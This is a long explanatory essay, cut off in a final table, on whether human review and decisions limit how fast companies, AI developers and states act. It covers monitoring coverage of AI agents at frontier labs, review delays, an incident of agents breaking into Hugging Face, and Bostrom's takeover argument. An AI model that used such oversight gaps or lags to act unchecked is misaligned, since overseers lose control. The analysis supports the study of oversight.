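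The other reading is that companies remove the limit by dropping or automating human review. The company He and colleagues studied did both, and late in the study it began to let some changes through with AI review and automatic approval. Coding tools increasingly allow this. *Who Approved This?* (2026), a study of coding agents at a financial technology start-up, cites a September 2026 notice from GitHub that its Copilot reviewer can now approve pull requests.

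The second reading describes He and colleagues' company better. People could examine only so much code, but the company still merged twice as much per developer. The claim that an organization is no faster than its members holds only if people keep the serial steps, and at this company they kept fewer of them each month. The formula with an elasticity of 0.25 can't capture the choice to hand over those steps, because human effort is essential in it at every stage that AI has not fully taken over.

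Still, the first reading holds for some steps that a company doesn't control. A company can approve its own code automatically, but it can't make customers try new apps any faster. A company that finds serious defects in unread code may also bring reviewers back. Both studies followed developers only until spring 2026, so they can't show whether the savings last or what newer models have changed.

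### Software and other kinds of work

Software is unusually easy to hand over to machines because automated tests catch many mistakes within minutes, and a team can often undo a bad change the same day. A bank making a loan or a firm buying another company has no such test beforehand and cannot easily reverse a bad decision. These organizations have better reasons to keep human approval, and the law sometimes requires it. Demirer and colleagues warn that their estimates may not apply to other fields, because software is by far the most advanced use of generative AI.

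Because these changes are easy to reverse, flat revert rates are also weaker evidence that other kinds of work can safely skip review. A company can reasonably skip some reviews if most errors show up quickly and are easy to fix. In a field where mistakes take years to appear, managers could do the same, see no immediate harm and wrongly conclude that the reviews had been useless.

Approving a pull request is also a small decision. By the end of He and colleagues' study, a pull request typically had about 61 lines of code. Their records leave out design work and meetings, where people decide what to build. A company could therefore merge changes twice as fast without choosing its next product any sooner.

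## AI developers that pass review and decisions to AI

The software company that He and colleagues studied bought its AI tools from others. The companies that build such tools have gone further by also using AI agents for the research that produces their next models. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) collects what these developers have disclosed about this practice. It defines "handoff" as the gradual transfer of AI research and development to agents inside the company. The handoff would be complete when no person directs, carries out, reviews or authorizes any of the work.

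The report comes from Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, and it asks the US government to set a standard for what developers disclose. In January 2026 Apollo Research (2026) announced a team to build products for monitoring AI agents, so it may benefit if governments take up the subject. However, most of the report's figures come from the companies' own publications and are harder to dispute than its conclusions.

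### Work, review and decisions

Pistillo and colleagues divide AI research into three steps that a company can hand to AI separately. Doing the work includes writing code and preparing training data. Reviewing means watching agents for harmful behaviour and checking the quality of their work. Deciding means choosing research questions and experiments, and approving steps that would be hard to reverse, such as starting a costly training run or releasing a model.

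| Measure | Company | Figure | Date (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents doing research and engineering at any one time | Anthropic | About 30,000 | August |
| Share of merged code that AI wrote | Anthropic | Over 90% | November |
| Share of research and development that AI leads | Anthropic | 26%, up from under 1% in February | August |
| Days of agent work per day of human work in research | OpenAI | 5.7 | November |
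| Agent activity sent to people for safety review | OpenAI | Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 coding sessions | March |
| Agent activity that people review for safety | Anthropic | About 1 in 1 to 2 million sessions | August |
| Share of session time spent waiting for a person | Anthropic | About 80% | October |

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports the numbers of agents and the share that AI leads. The share of code comes from Anthropic's announcement of Claude Fable 5.2, and the waiting time comes from its study of how employment at the company is changing. OpenAI published its two figures in one post on research and one on monitoring.

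Anthropic rates its work on a six-level scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. The 26% is the share of work that AI "leads", which means that agents complete most of a task from a general request while people supervise, correct the course and approve the result. On more than 90% of the work, AI at least "collaborates", which means that agents do large parts under close direction. Anthropic reports no measured part of the work as fully autonomous.

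The jump to 26% suggests that within six months people stopped making many of the small choices that lead to a result. Pistillo and colleagues treat it as a sign that safety assessments and decisions to release models are passing to agents, but the definition doesn't support that, because people still approve the results.

### How much agent activity people review

Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 session transcripts a week as possibly harmful, or one to two in every thousand. This implies 50 to 100 million transcripts a week in total. After further automatic filtering, people read about 50 of the flagged transcripts.

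Nobody could read all 50 million transcripts. At one minute each, reading them would take about 21,000 reviewers a 40-hour week. OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, used about 10,000 agents and 130 billion tokens over 88 hours. Pistillo and colleagues estimate that one person would need 3,500 to 4,500 years of full-time work to read that much text. A computer could check the finished proof, so people did not have to follow how the agents had found it. Few decisions about research or safety can be checked this way.

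The small percentages cover only dedicated safety review, and Anthropic's cover only its most-used internal platform. Engineers also look at code before merging it, and researchers read their experiment results, so people see far more of the agents' work than one session in a million. It is less certain how carefully they look, since Anthropic acknowledged in February 2026 that its teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand.

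Reading 50 transcripts a week could be enough if the filters pick out the right ones. Apollo has tested both companies' automated monitors by planting problems in real agent sessions and counting how many the monitors missed. Neither company has published a similar test of the people who review what the monitors flag. Pistillo and colleagues propose such a test, modeled on US airport security, where the government projects images of fictitious weapons onto X-ray screens to see whether staff notice them.

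Review also takes time, and agents can keep working in the meantime. Anthropic says its reviews almost always happen within a week, and within a few days when a model is newly deployed. In one incident that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026, its monitoring system flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but the company took another 2.5 hours to stop the run. In that time, an agent writing continuously at the speed of Claude Opus 5 could produce about 360,000 words, which would take a person 25 hours to read. Pistillo and colleagues give no such timings for the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

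They also warn that an incident producing 5,000 flags could take years to clear at 50 reviews a week. Anthropic's monitors already produce 20 times that many flags in an ordinary week, so the example holds only if all 5,000 get through the automatic filters. The company could also reassign staff in an emergency. But queueing theory predicts that a small team with a fixed weekly capacity will still face steep delays when requests surge.

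### Why the remaining human steps look costlier

When a company automates one step, the others take up a larger share of the total time, as Amdahl's law implies. Suppose a round of research takes people 100 hours, with 60 spent on the work, 30 on review and 10 on decisions, and that AI can do any of these steps in a tenth of the time.

| Steps passed to AI | Total time | Overall gain | Share of time people still take |
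|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 hours | 1 | 100% |
| Work | 46 hours | 2.2 times | 87% |
| Work and review | 19 hours | 5.3 times | 53% |
| Work, review and decisions | 10 hours | 10 times | 0% |

Automating only the decisions would save the company nine hours out of 100 and make it about 10% faster. Once AI does the work and the review, those nine hours are almost half of the remaining time, so automating the decisions nearly doubles the company's speed. Although people decide as quickly as before, a manager who considered ten hours of deliberation a minor delay at the start may now see it as the main obstacle. The pressure to automate decisions grows if a rival has already done so.

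Anthropic's figure for waiting time fits this account. Suppose a researcher runs five sessions at once, and in each one the agent works for ten minutes and then needs ten minutes of the researcher's attention. The researcher would get back to each session every 50 minutes, so each agent would wait for 40 of those minutes, or 80% of the time, even though the researcher never stops working. If the agents no longer needed the researcher, they could do five times as much work.

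The 80% could also come from sessions that people leave open while they eat lunch or sleep. An idle session uses very little computing power, so the figure doesn't mean that 80% of Anthropic's computing power is wasted. It supports the view that people are a bottleneck for individual sessions, but it can't show how much faster the research as a whole would go without them.

### Why decisions have moved least

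People at both companies still set the broad direction of research and approve the most consequential steps. The approvers include chief executives, chief scientists and safety committees. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that AI cannot yet design and develop its own successor without people.

One likely reason is that decisions take up little of the time at first, so a company gains more by automating the work. Mistaken decisions are also harder to catch and correct than mistakes in code. A company may not learn for months that it chose the wrong line of research, and it can't fully take back a model whose files it has released. Large training runs take computing power away from other uses. Pistillo and colleagues quote an estimate that a company with a hundredth of its current computing power would probably make less progress than it does today, even if it employed all the world's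 most brilliant people.

Smaller decisions have started to pass from people to AI. In one Anthropic project, AI agents designed every experiment, and setting the direction was "the only meaningful role a human played". Anthropic is considering a rule that people must review and approve certain decisions, but has not yet said which ones.

A person can also keep the right to decide but in practice leave the choice to the agent. Pistillo and colleagues describe an Anthropic trial in which the researchers secretly assigned each participant's AI agent an option to favour. People chose that option 86% of the time. This is more worrying if they would rarely have chosen it unaided, but Pistillo and colleagues do not report that rate. A company could test its managers by mixing deliberately flawed proposals with the agents' real ones and counting how many of the flawed ones the managers reject.

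### METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside study of how all this has affected the pace of research. METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the study's methods. A team equal to about two and a half full-time people spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic provided its models free for the analysis.

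METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's main measurement compares how fast scores rose before and after October 2025 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

| Basis of the estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
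|---|---|
| Main measurement | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways to analyse the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

METR suggests that the figure of 1.4 may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. In the first case, some of the apparent acceleration would come from an error in the starting point.

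Adding scores for Anthropic's unreleased internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its own successors), Mowshowitz (2026) notes that the scores of public models alone could reflect a single jump followed by progress at the old rate. The internal models' scores fit that explanation poorly.

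Scores were already rising quickly in the earlier period. Epoch AI, which publishes the original index, found that the best score across all developers began to rise 90% faster in April 2024. METR is therefore measuring a second speed-up, and AI assistance does not necessarily explain both.

METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If progress has doubled and 80% of the increase comes from AI, Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, but thought that causes other than AI probably played a larger part in late 2025. Much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, where AI may improve fastest.

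Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the assessment, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to withhold "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR kept the right to disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that material. METR also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the matter.

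According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Human review and decisions are likely candidates for such a bottleneck, so the finding is relevant to the claim that an organization is no faster than its members. But Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't see how METR weighed them.

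The estimate is compatible with the companies' statements that people still make the consequential decisions. Even with people making those decisions, a company where AI writes over 90% of the code is improving its models about twice as fast. Human decisions could be part of the reason the speedup isn't tenfold, along with limited computing power and experiments that take a fixed time to run.

### From faster staff to faster progress

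Anthropic also reported an eightfold rise in code for the second quarter of 2026. Kwa, a researcher at METR, considers what this implies if other work is a strict bottleneck. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI makes coding instantaneous, they can do at most twice as much of everything else. They then need at most twice as much code, assuming each project needs the same amount as before. An eightfold rise must therefore include code they would not have bothered to write before, such as tests of less promising ideas. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions, but the example shows how a company could produce eight times the code without doing nearly eight times the research.

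Even a good measure of how much faster employees work would leave a large uncertainty about overall progress, because estimates of the speedup needed to double it range from about five times to about 40. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic estimated that its employees had become about four times as productive, and that doubling overall progress this way would take a gain roughly ten times larger. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* questioned both numbers. It offered a guess that making researchers about five times faster would be enough, while a model from the AI Futures Project's forecasters implied about eight times.

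### Figures that companies choose to publish

The figures these companies publish voluntarily can establish that agents do a large part of their work, and that this part has grown quickly. If Anthropic applied the same scale both times, errors of definition are unlikely to explain a rise from under 1% to 26% in six months. Some of the disclosures, such as the 50 transcripts a week, are also unflattering, so the company is less likely to have shaped them to look good.

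These figures are much less useful for comparing companies. OpenAI counts days of agent work and Anthropic counts agents, and neither measures how much useful research the agents produce. The figures do not show whether the people who approve results understand them. Anthropic also has conflicting reasons to shade its numbers, because it is preparing to sell shares to the public and may want investors to see rapid progress and regulators to see careful control.

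In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this statement with the private version that METR read, which gave a central estimate just below a twofold speed-up. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. The public statement was accurate on the company's best estimate but hid how close that estimate was to a doubling. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the report's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better.

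Anthropic's safety policy has an early-warning threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. According to Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic said in a securities filing of 2 November that it might soon meet the policy's definition of such acceleration.

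Staff surveys cannot replace outside measurement. In a May review, METR (2026) concluded that an internal survey Anthropic had cited in an earlier risk report gave little evidence about the level of risk. METR objected to the survey's sample size and the framing of its questions, and noted that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

Anthropic says it plans to have evaluators from several outside organizations verify figures like these, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. Outside access can still narrow during a review. METR's assessment was originally going to verify how much computing power Anthropic devotes to safety, but that check was dropped partway through.

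## Wars, crises and rivals' time to respond

No regulator has authority over a state the way a government has over a company, but political scientists have long argued that other states restrain it. In balance-of-power theory, when one state threatens to dominate its neighbours, they ally or arm against it until it no longer can. This applies the claim about rivals to countries, and researchers can test it on a far longer record than the one for business.

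### What balancing requires

A state that wants to balance against another has to notice the threat, agree on an answer and build up enough strength. These steps mostly happen in order, so their delays add up. *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007) describes two ways to build strength. States can form alliances or arm themselves, often by copying the leading state's weapons and institutions.

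Governments often can't tell which state is the main danger, and a weak neighbour may look more threatening than a strong state far away. Even when they agree, each would prefer that the others confront the danger, and some join the stronger side for a share of its gains. An expanding state can encourage this by making its rivals separate offers. Theorists of collective action therefore expect balancing, in which states join forces against a threat, to be "slow and inefficient", as Kaufman and colleagues put it, and one state may win before the others combine.

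These obstacles have little to do with how fast people think. For example, a king who fully understands the danger may still wait for his neighbour to raise an army first.

### A test on ancient empires

Most evidence for balance of power theory comes from modern Europe, where no state dominated the others for long. But scholars developed the theory to explain Europe, so European history can't confirm that it holds elsewhere. *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little and colleagues, 2007) therefore compared eight premodern or non-European systems of states across more than 2,000 years. The companion book covers the same history, from the Assyrian Empire (900 to 600 BCE) to East Asia between 1300 and 1900.

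They found no general tendency towards balance. In the book's cases, the usual outcome was hegemony, in which one state controls the foreign policy of others. The political scientist Daniel Nexon reviewed this and other research in 2009 and concluded in Duck of Minerva's *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?* that the evidence contradicted the stronger versions of the theory.

Qin's rise in ancient China is a good example because its timing is fairly well known. The state began its major reforms around 356 BCE and conquered the last of its six main rivals in 221 BCE, with the final conquests taking only nine years. Those rivals had about 135 years to respond to the reforms, and all sides made decisions at human speed.

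Equal speed and plenty of time therefore do not guarantee balance. The tests provide weaker evidence on whether balancing can succeed without time, because they mainly compare who ended up dominant, not how many years the others had to react. Eight cases are also a small sample, and Kaufman and colleagues count a system as hierarchical if one state dominates most of it. By that standard, Rome's system was hierarchical even though the Parthian Empire remained independent.

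### Powell on sudden shifts in power

A state that sees a rival growing stronger may attack while it still has time. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) asks why states fight at all, since war destroys some of what they are fighting over and some peaceful division should leave both better off. He argues that states can't always trust each other to keep such a bargain. A rising state can promise not to exploit its future strength, but nobody can hold it to that promise once it is strong.

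In Powell's simplest case, power shifts once and both sides care a great deal about the future. The declining state prefers to fight now if:

Δ(1 − d) > d

Here Δ is the rise in the other side's chance of winning a war, and d is the share of the value that war would destroy. If war would destroy 20% of the value, the declining state attacks when it expects the other side's chance of winning to rise by more than 25 percentage points.

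The speed of the change matters too. Suppose two states share a territory, war destroys 20% of its value, and each year's benefits count 5% less than the previous year's. The declining state has a 60% chance of winning now, but its chance will fall to 30%. Attacking now is worth 60% × 80%, or 48% of the territory's original value. After the shift, the other state could get 70% × 80%, or 56%, by fighting, so it will accept no less and the declining state will keep 44%. To prevent an attack now, the rising state can offer all the territory's benefits until it reaches full strength.

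| Time for power to shift | Most the declining state can get from peace | Value of attacking now |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 46.8% | 48% |
| 2 years | 49.5% | 48% |

If a shift in power takes one year, the rising state can't offer the declining state enough to stop it from attacking, but a peaceful deal is possible if the shift is spread evenly over two years. Halfway through those two years, an attack would be worth only 36% to the declining state, so it would have no reason to break the deal then.

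Economic growth may seldom cause shifts this large and sudden. *An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs, 2018) calls large and rapid economic shifts "exceedingly rare". A new weapon can change the balance of power faster.

More time to learn about a rival doesn't always favour peace either. Powell points out that in the 1930s Britain was at first unsure how much Hitler wanted. As it learned more, it became convinced it could not accept his demands.

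### Schelling on surprise attack

Powell treats the advantage of striking first as another sudden shift in power, because a state that keeps negotiating gives its opponent the chance to strike first. The economist Thomas Schelling (1980) illustrates the fear of being struck first in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, with a householder who takes a gun downstairs and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to.

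In Schelling's model, peace is worth 1 to each side and a simultaneous attack is worth 0. A successful surprise attack is worth h to the attacker and −h to the victim. Each side does better by waiting if it thinks the chance of an unprovoked attack by the other is below 1 − h. That threshold is 50% when h is 0.5, but only 10% when h is 0.9.

Schelling found that mutual suspicion does not escalate between calm players who both know these numbers, although he had expected it to. For them, the size of the original danger alone determines whether an attack is justified. Suspicion does escalate when people shoot out of nervousness or depend on a warning system that makes mistakes.

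Such a system can miss a real attack or mistake a seagull for a bomber. With a given system, a government can usually reduce one kind of error only by accepting more of the other. If it becomes more afraid of attack, it will act on weaker evidence, which makes an accidental attack more likely. Its rival then has more to fear and may do the same. Individuals face the same trade-off between speed and accuracy, but between rivals, each side's haste also gives the other a reason to hurry.

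### Land taken before the victim can respond

In a fait accompli, a state seizes territory and relies on the victim not to go to war over it. Altman (2017), in *By Fait Accompli, Not Coercion*, identified 112 of these seizures between 1918 and 2016. In the same period, only 13 publicly declared threats of force led another state to give up territory. Private threats leave fewer records, so the true gap may be smaller.

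Altman's newer book, *Taking Territory*, uses data on 175 attempts at conquest between 1918 and 2024. According to the Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026), the book finds that before 1945 states often started a war and then tried to occupy large areas. Since then they have more often taken a small area and tried to avoid war.

The numbers suggest that acting before anyone can object is a common way to gain land. They don't show that it succeeds because of speed alone, since a victim with plenty of time to respond may still decide that a small, thinly populated place isn't worth a war.

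A slow response can also succeed if the seizure can be reversed. Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands on 2 April 1982, and Britain needed weeks to sail a fleet there, but the Argentine forces surrendered on 14 June, 73 days after the invasion. In 2014, Russia signed a treaty annexing Crimea 19 days after seizing the regional parliament, and Ukraine did not retake the peninsula. Ukraine's military weakness and the risk of a wider war with Russia probably mattered more than Russia's speed.

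### July 1914

On 28 June 1914, a Bosnian Serb in Sarajevo assassinated the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne. Austria-Hungary took 25 days to send Serbia an ultimatum, partly because Hungary's prime minister at first opposed war and many soldiers were on leave for the harvest. It also waited until the French president was leaving Russia after a state visit, so that the allied French and Russian leaders could not plan a response in person. The deadlines that followed were much shorter.

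| Date | Demand | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 23 July | Austria-Hungary tells Serbia to accept its terms | 48 hours |
| 31 July | Germany tells Russia to stop mobilizing | 12 hours |
| 31 July | Germany asks France whether it will stay neutral | 18 hours |
| 2 August | Germany tells Belgium to let its army through | 12 hours |
| 4 August | Britain tells Germany to respect Belgian neutrality | Until midnight in Berlin |

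Military timetables made delay risky. Germany planned to defeat France in about six weeks, before Russia could assemble its full army, and every day of Russian mobilization left less time to do so. The plan also required German troops to attack the Belgian city of Liège within days of mobilizing. After Russia ordered general mobilization on 30 July 1914, German generals had a strong reason to want the diplomatic talks to end.

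A few more days might have mattered. Kaiser Wilhelm II read Serbia's conciliatory reply only on 28 July 1914 and decided it removed any reason for war. He proposed that Austria-Hungary occupy Belgrade and then negotiate. But Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia the same day, and the German chancellor altered the proposal and passed it on late.

Historians disagree about how much the timetables mattered. A. J. P. Taylor argued in *War by Time-Table* (1969) that they carried leaders into a war few of them wanted. Marc Trachtenberg replied that those leaders understood what mobilization meant and did not lose control. Fritz Fischer held that Germany's leaders were willing to start a European war. They expected Russia to be much stronger by about 1917, and so had the motive for preventive war that Powell describes. Christopher Clark, in *The Sleepwalkers* (2012), spreads the responsibility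 across several governments.

A slower final week could plausibly have prevented war that summer. If Fischer is right, though, the motive would have remained, and a slower week would perhaps only have delayed the war. Austria-Hungary might also have kept the conflict local by acting sooner, while other countries were still shocked by the assassination.

### October 1962

On 16 October 1962, President John F. Kennedy learned that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. That day, he and most of his advisers leaned towards an air strike, but after six days of secret debate he announced a naval blockade instead. He later said that they would probably have chosen less prudently if they had been forced to act within 24 hours.

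During the Cuban missile crisis, American leaders did not know that Soviet forces in Cuba already had about 100 tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for use on the battlefield. Soviet troops might have used them if the United States had launched an air strike and then invaded.

The United States had the six days only because the Soviet government didn't know that American planes had photographed the missiles. More time might not have helped, since Soviet crews were getting more of the missiles ready to fire.

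Slow messages did not help in the same way, because nobody was using that time to think. On 26 October, a long letter from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, took about 12 hours to go through the American embassy in Moscow and reach Washington in full. A second letter with tougher terms arrived before Kennedy had answered the first. Because a broadcast was faster than a cable, Khrushchev announced by radio on 28 October that he would withdraw the missiles. The following June, the two governments agreed to set up a direct line.

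Historians disagree about what the deliberation achieved. Sheldon Stern, who studied Kennedy's secret recordings of the meetings, gives much of the credit to Kennedy's own resistance to military action and less to the group. Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state who had urged an air strike, attributed the outcome to luck. But the recordings show that on the first day Kennedy favoured a strike, so the extra days probably did make war less likely.

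### The American nuclear monopoly, 1945 to 1949

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own in August 1949. For the four years in between, only the United States had nuclear weapons, yet it did not use them to dominate other countries. If a technological lead were enough to give a country a decisive strategic advantage, meaning the ability to dominate all rivals, this would seem to have been the best opportunity.

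The American lead in atomic weapons was smaller in practice than it looked. According to official figures, the United States had 2 bombs in 1945, 9 in 1946, 13 in 1947 and 50 in 1948. In 1948 the Air Force had only about 30 bombers able to carry them, and a team of 39 people needed about two days to assemble one bomb. The Soviet army could meanwhile have overrun much of Western Europe.

The Soviet Union also began to respond before the American nuclear monopoly existed, by starting its own bomb project during the war. Spies inside the American project probably saved it a year or more. When Soviet forces blocked the roads and railways to West Berlin in 1948, the United States moved bombers to Britain but did not attack, and supplied the city by air instead.

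The American nuclear monopoly might have become much more dangerous if it had lasted longer. American intelligence had considered mid-1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb. The United States had about 170 bombs when the Soviet Union tested its first in 1949, and more than 1,000 by 1953.

It is uncertain whether American leaders would have used that power. The historian David Rosenberg has documented how few usable weapons they had in the early years, which suggests that they held back partly because they had to. Nina Tannenwald, in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), gives more weight to a growing moral aversion to using nuclear weapons. Some Americans advocated preventive war, but President Truman rejected it. The case is evidence that a large lead doesn't have to result in domination, though we can't separate the effect of slow production from that of unwilling leaders.

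### Minutes to decide on a nuclear launch

A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States, and one launched from a submarine near the coast might take 10 to 15. Officers need part of that time to confirm the warning, reach the president and pass an order to the launch crews. Ronald Reagan complained in his memoirs that a president would have six minutes to decide. At the average reading speed of 238 words a minute, a president could read about 1,400 words in that time.

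The American president alone can order a nuclear launch, because the checks that slow civil government would take longer than an incoming missile's flight. In 2024 the presidents of the United States and China agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but their agreement doesn't give the person deciding any more time.

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system indicated that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged that a real first strike would involve many more and told his superiors it was a false alarm. Sunlight reflected off clouds had probably triggered the warning. Petrov had no authority to launch anything, and his superiors might also have doubted the warning, so it is unclear how close the incident came to war. More time would still have helped, because ground radar could have checked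 the warning a few minutes later.

### AI targeting in the 2026 war with Iran

AI has sped up other military decisions. On 28 February 2026, the United States and Israel began a war against Iran. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven, an AI-enabled system from the software company Palantir, helped forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

That is an average of one target every 86 seconds, but this measures throughput, not the time anyone spent on each target. If every target needed 20 minutes of one person's attention, 14 people on duty could have kept up. Planners may also have chosen many of the targets long before the war. A 2024 study by Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University reported that an American army unit using Maven needed about 20 people for targeting work that had taken about 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If that comparison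 is fair, software has replaced much of the human work, and fewer people now look at each target.

One of the first day's strikes hit a school in the Iranian city of Minab. Iranian health officials and state media put the death toll at 175, according to early reports collected by newsnclues (2026), and Newsweek later put the number of children killed at about 120. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth at first said only that the United States was investigating. US officials have since told reporters that outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI were to blame, but the Pentagon had not released its findings by late November.

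Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). The system reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

The reporting shows a very high rate of AI-assisted strikes and a deadly mistake during them, but not that the pace caused the mistake. People working from the same outdated intelligence could have made it at any speed, although a slower process would have given them more chance to heed the warnings.

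### Checks that don't depend on a fast response

Alliances, rearmament, sanctions and diplomacy all take time to work after a threat appears, and a fast enough attacker could finish before they had any effect. Deterrence can still work if the attacker knows in advance that it will suffer the harm the victim can inflict in the first few minutes.

A government that is sure its nuclear forces can survive a first strike doesn't have to decide immediately whether a warning is real, because it can still retaliate later. In *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, Schelling wanted forces that would not go off "like a match in a fireworks factory" at the first alarm.

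Schelling's book uses simple arithmetic to show how larger numbers of missiles can help. In its example, each attacking missile has a 50% chance of destroying one of the defender's, and the defender needs 100 left to retaliate effectively.

| Defender's missiles | Missiles needed to cut them to 100 |
|---|---|
| 200 | about 200 |
| 400 | about 800 |
| 800 | about 2,400 |

By this calculation, a surprise attack becomes harder when both sides have more missiles. The result assumes that each missile can destroy at most one other. Both superpowers later put several warheads on a single missile, which made striking first more attractive again. Missile submarines avoid much of this problem as long as the enemy can't find them. Schelling thought the United States had to look for ways to detect submarines but should hope that none existed.

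Survivable nuclear weapons are a poor defence against the small seizures in Altman's data, because few attackers would believe that a government would risk nuclear war over an island. In slides published by the research firm NSI (2018), Altman recommends tripwires for these cases, meaning small groups of troops who can't stop an invasion but whose deaths would probably draw their country into the war. Altman's precedent is the Western garrison in West Berlin, deep inside Soviet-controlled territory. A tripwire works only if the rival believes that the deaths would lead to war, and it can also provoke the rival it is meant to deter.

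States have to set up these defences before they need them. The first American submarine armed with nuclear ballistic missiles went on patrol in November 1960, more than 15 years after the first atomic test. Until then, American retaliation depended mainly on bombers that a surprise attack might have destroyed on the ground.

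## Whether much faster AI could act before anyone responds

The United States was the only nuclear power for four years, but that did not let it dominate its rivals. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argues that a fast enough AI could turn a much shorter lead into a decisive one, and Arbital gives a similar argument. Both arguments start from how slow people and institutions would seem to a mind that thinks far faster.

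### Waiting at 100 times human speed

Bostrom imagines an emulation, a human brain copied into software, that runs 10,000 times faster than the original. *On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) quotes a passage in which this emulation reads a book in a few seconds and writes a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. A teacup dropped from one metre lands in just under half a second, which would seem to the emulation like about 75 minutes.

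A mind only 100 times faster than a person would still find most human responses very slow. The table shows how much thinking time such a mind would have during some of the delays from earlier sections.

| Response | Clock time | Thinking time at 100 times human speed |
|---|---|---|
| Futures exchange's pause in the Flash Crash | 5 seconds | 8 minutes |
| OpenAI stopping a run that a person was already reviewing | 2.5 hours | 10 days |
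| Wait between weekly executive meetings | 1 week | 1.9 years |
| Strategic decision at Eisenhardt's fast firms | 2.8 months | 23 years |
| Reviews, comments and final wait for a major US rule | 9 months | 75 years |

An AI with the equivalent of 75 years to think about a regulator's next move could plan for every likely move. But how much it could do in that time would depend on how often it had to wait for something slower.

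### How a short lead could become decisive

*Superintelligence 6* gives Bostrom's formula for how quickly an AI system improves:

Rate of improvement = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving an AI system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. People supply most of the effort at first, but after a point Bostrom calls the crossover, the system supplies most of it, so each improvement adds to the effort behind the next. Progress then speeds up unless recalcitrance rises to match.

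Bostrom then compares how long AI takes to go from human level to far above it with the gap between competing projects. If the leader is two months ahead and makes this change in two weeks, it finishes before the second project starts. If the change takes three years, the two projects improve side by side for 34 of the leader's 36 months.

The effect of a lead therefore depends on how fast capability is growing. As an illustration, suppose that a single number could measure capability and that it doubled at a steady rate for every project. The leader's advantage would be:

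Leader's capability / follower's capability = 2^(lead / doubling time)

A two-month lead makes the leader 12% more capable if capability doubles every year, four times as capable if it doubles every month, and about 400 times as capable if it doubles every week.

Speed is only part of Arbital's case. A machine could also improve its own algorithms much more deeply than a company can, and run copies of itself that cooperate perfectly. It might use these abilities to invent technology to make up for starting with few resources. An AI with these advantages could be dangerous even if it thought no faster than a person.

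### A two-month lead with some waiting

A two-month lead at 100 times human speed is worth 200 months of thinking only if the leader never has to wait. Suppose instead that a tenth of the original working time goes on steps that the outside world sets the pace of, such as deliveries or laboratory tests. By Amdahl's law, the overall gain is:

1 / (0.1 + 0.9/100) = 9.2

In that case, two months produce about as much progress as people make in 18 months. The next table shows how this result changes with the share of the work that has to wait.

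| Share of work that waits | Progress in two months at 100 times human speed | Progress in two months at 10,000 times human speed |
|---|---|---|
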